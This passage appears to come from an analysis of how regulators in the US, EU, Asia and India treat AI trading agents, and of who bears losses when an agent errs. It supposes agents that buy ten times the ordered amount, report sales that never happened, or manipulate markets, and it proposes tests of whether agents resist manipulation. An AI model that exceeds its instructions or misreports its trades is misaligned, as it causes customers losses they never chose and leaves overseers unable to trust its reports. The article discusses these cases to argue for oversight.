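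They requested answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) reports that the SEC had published none by 13 August and that nothing compels it to answer a letter from members of the minority party. In October, the head of the SEC's investment management division told advisers not to "wait for regulators to hold your hands" (Jarvis, 2026, *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance*). The same week, the SEC announced that it would examine financial firms' use of AI, but according to *SEC To Check Firms' Preparedness For AI Cyberattacks* (Corso, 2026), the purpose is to protect against cyberattacks, not to assess the quality of agents' trades.

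### Who pays when the agent is wrong?

If a customer tells an agent to buy $100 of a stock after each 2% fall and the agent buys $1,000 instead, the customer bears any loss under the brokers' terms. Robinhood's disclosures state that the company doesn't control, supervise, monitor or audit connected agents.

But such terms can't remove every duty. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 voids any contract term that waives compliance with the Act or its rules. A broker covered by the market access rule has to check an agent's orders whatever the customer has signed. The $1,000 order would probably pass those checks, though, because its size is normal.

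Regulation Best Interest, which requires brokers to act in retail customers' best interest when they recommend an investment, might help this customer. But if the customer's own agent picked the stock, the broker can argue that it recommended nothing, and the model's developer can argue that it sells a general-purpose program, not investment advice. A court might reject either defense, but the agent's owner can't rely on that.

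As elmerdata.ai argues, Atkins's principle doesn't settle who answers for a trading agent. It works when a broker builds an agent and offers it to customers. With a connected agent, the customer links a brokerage account to another company's model, so the broker, the model company and the customer can each say that somebody else deployed the tool.

The broker's position is harder to defend for in-app agents, because the broker selects the model and builds the tools around it. The employee agreement nevertheless attributed the agent's output to the model, not to Robinhood. It also made testers responsible for any market manipulation by the agent, even if they had not intended it. Manipulation often involves order patterns that a broker's surveillance can detect but an ordinary customer would not recognize.

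### Rules in other countries

RTS 6 binds investment firms, not private customers who use an agent. The EU's AI Act doesn't fill this gap, because its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and life and health insurance pricing but not trading. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, said in a 2024 statement that firms' management is responsible for decisions whether they are made by people or AI tools. Britain kept its own version of RTS 6 after leaving the EU. In January 2026, its Financial Conduct Authority opened a review of how AI, including agents, could change retail finance.

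Since November 2024, Hong Kong's securities regulator has treated the use of language models for investment recommendations as high-risk. Licensed firms must have a person review the output before it reaches the client, and must test whether the answers change when the prompt is reworded. That test suits language models much better than one written for fixed code. Singapore's regulator proposed guidelines in November 2025 that would cover AI agents at financial institutions. But in both places, the duties concern systems that the institutions use themselves.

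India comes closer to regulating customers' own programs. Its securities regulator issued rules in 2025 that have applied to all brokers since April 2026. Under these rules, orders from a trading algorithm must carry an identifier from the exchange, and brokers are responsible for handling customers' complaints. If users can't see or reproduce an algorithm's logic, its provider must register as a research analyst and keep a research report on the algorithm. If the logic changes, the provider must register the algorithm again.

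That last requirement would address unannounced model changes if the regulator treated a new model as new logic. But customers who build their own algorithms have to register them only if the algorithms place more than ten orders per second. A language-model agent that trades every few minutes is far below that threshold. The threshold makes sense for programs whose speed makes them dangerous, but it also exempts slow agents that are dangerous because they make bad decisions.

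### Are the existing rules enough?

Supporters of technology-neutral rules have a reasonable case. Knight's program used no AI, and the limits that would have contained its losses would also contain an agent's. Regulators can already punish firms that neglect their models. In 2025, two companies in the Two Sigma group paid $90 million to settle SEC charges that they had failed to address known weaknesses in their investment models, which an employee had altered without approval. Detailed rules about today's models would soon be out of date. People are free to buy a stock for any reason, and brokers have never tested whether their customers' ideas are good, so it would be strange to hold an agent's reasons to a higher standard.

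This last argument is persuasive about strategy but not about reliability. A customer who acts on a dream knows what they are buying. If an agent buys ten times the amount it was told to, or reports a sale that never happened, the customer didn't choose that risk and may have no practical way to discover it in advance. A firm that built such an agent for its own trading would have to test it. A customer who connects the same agent to a retail account has no such duty, the broker disclaims any audit, and the developer may never have tested the model with that prompt and those tools, so it is quite possible that nobody has tested the combination.

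A broker could test for this without judging anyone's strategy. In *Does Your AI Need a Boss?*, Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues advise companies to test their agents periodically under realistic and hostile conditions, to see whether the agents keep to their restrictions and resist manipulation. Robinhood already gives connected agents a tool that simulates an order and returns warnings. A broker could extend this to a simulated account and test each new agent there before it receives any money. The agent would have to follow simple instructions repeatedly, report its trades correctly, and cope with a rejected order and a false headline.

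Brokers have a reason not to test trading agents voluntarily. A broker that did could no longer say that it doesn't audit them, and a customer who lost money with an approved agent would have a better argument for compensation. If regulators required the same basic test of every broker and specified what passing it meant, a careful broker wouldn't take on more liability than a careless one.
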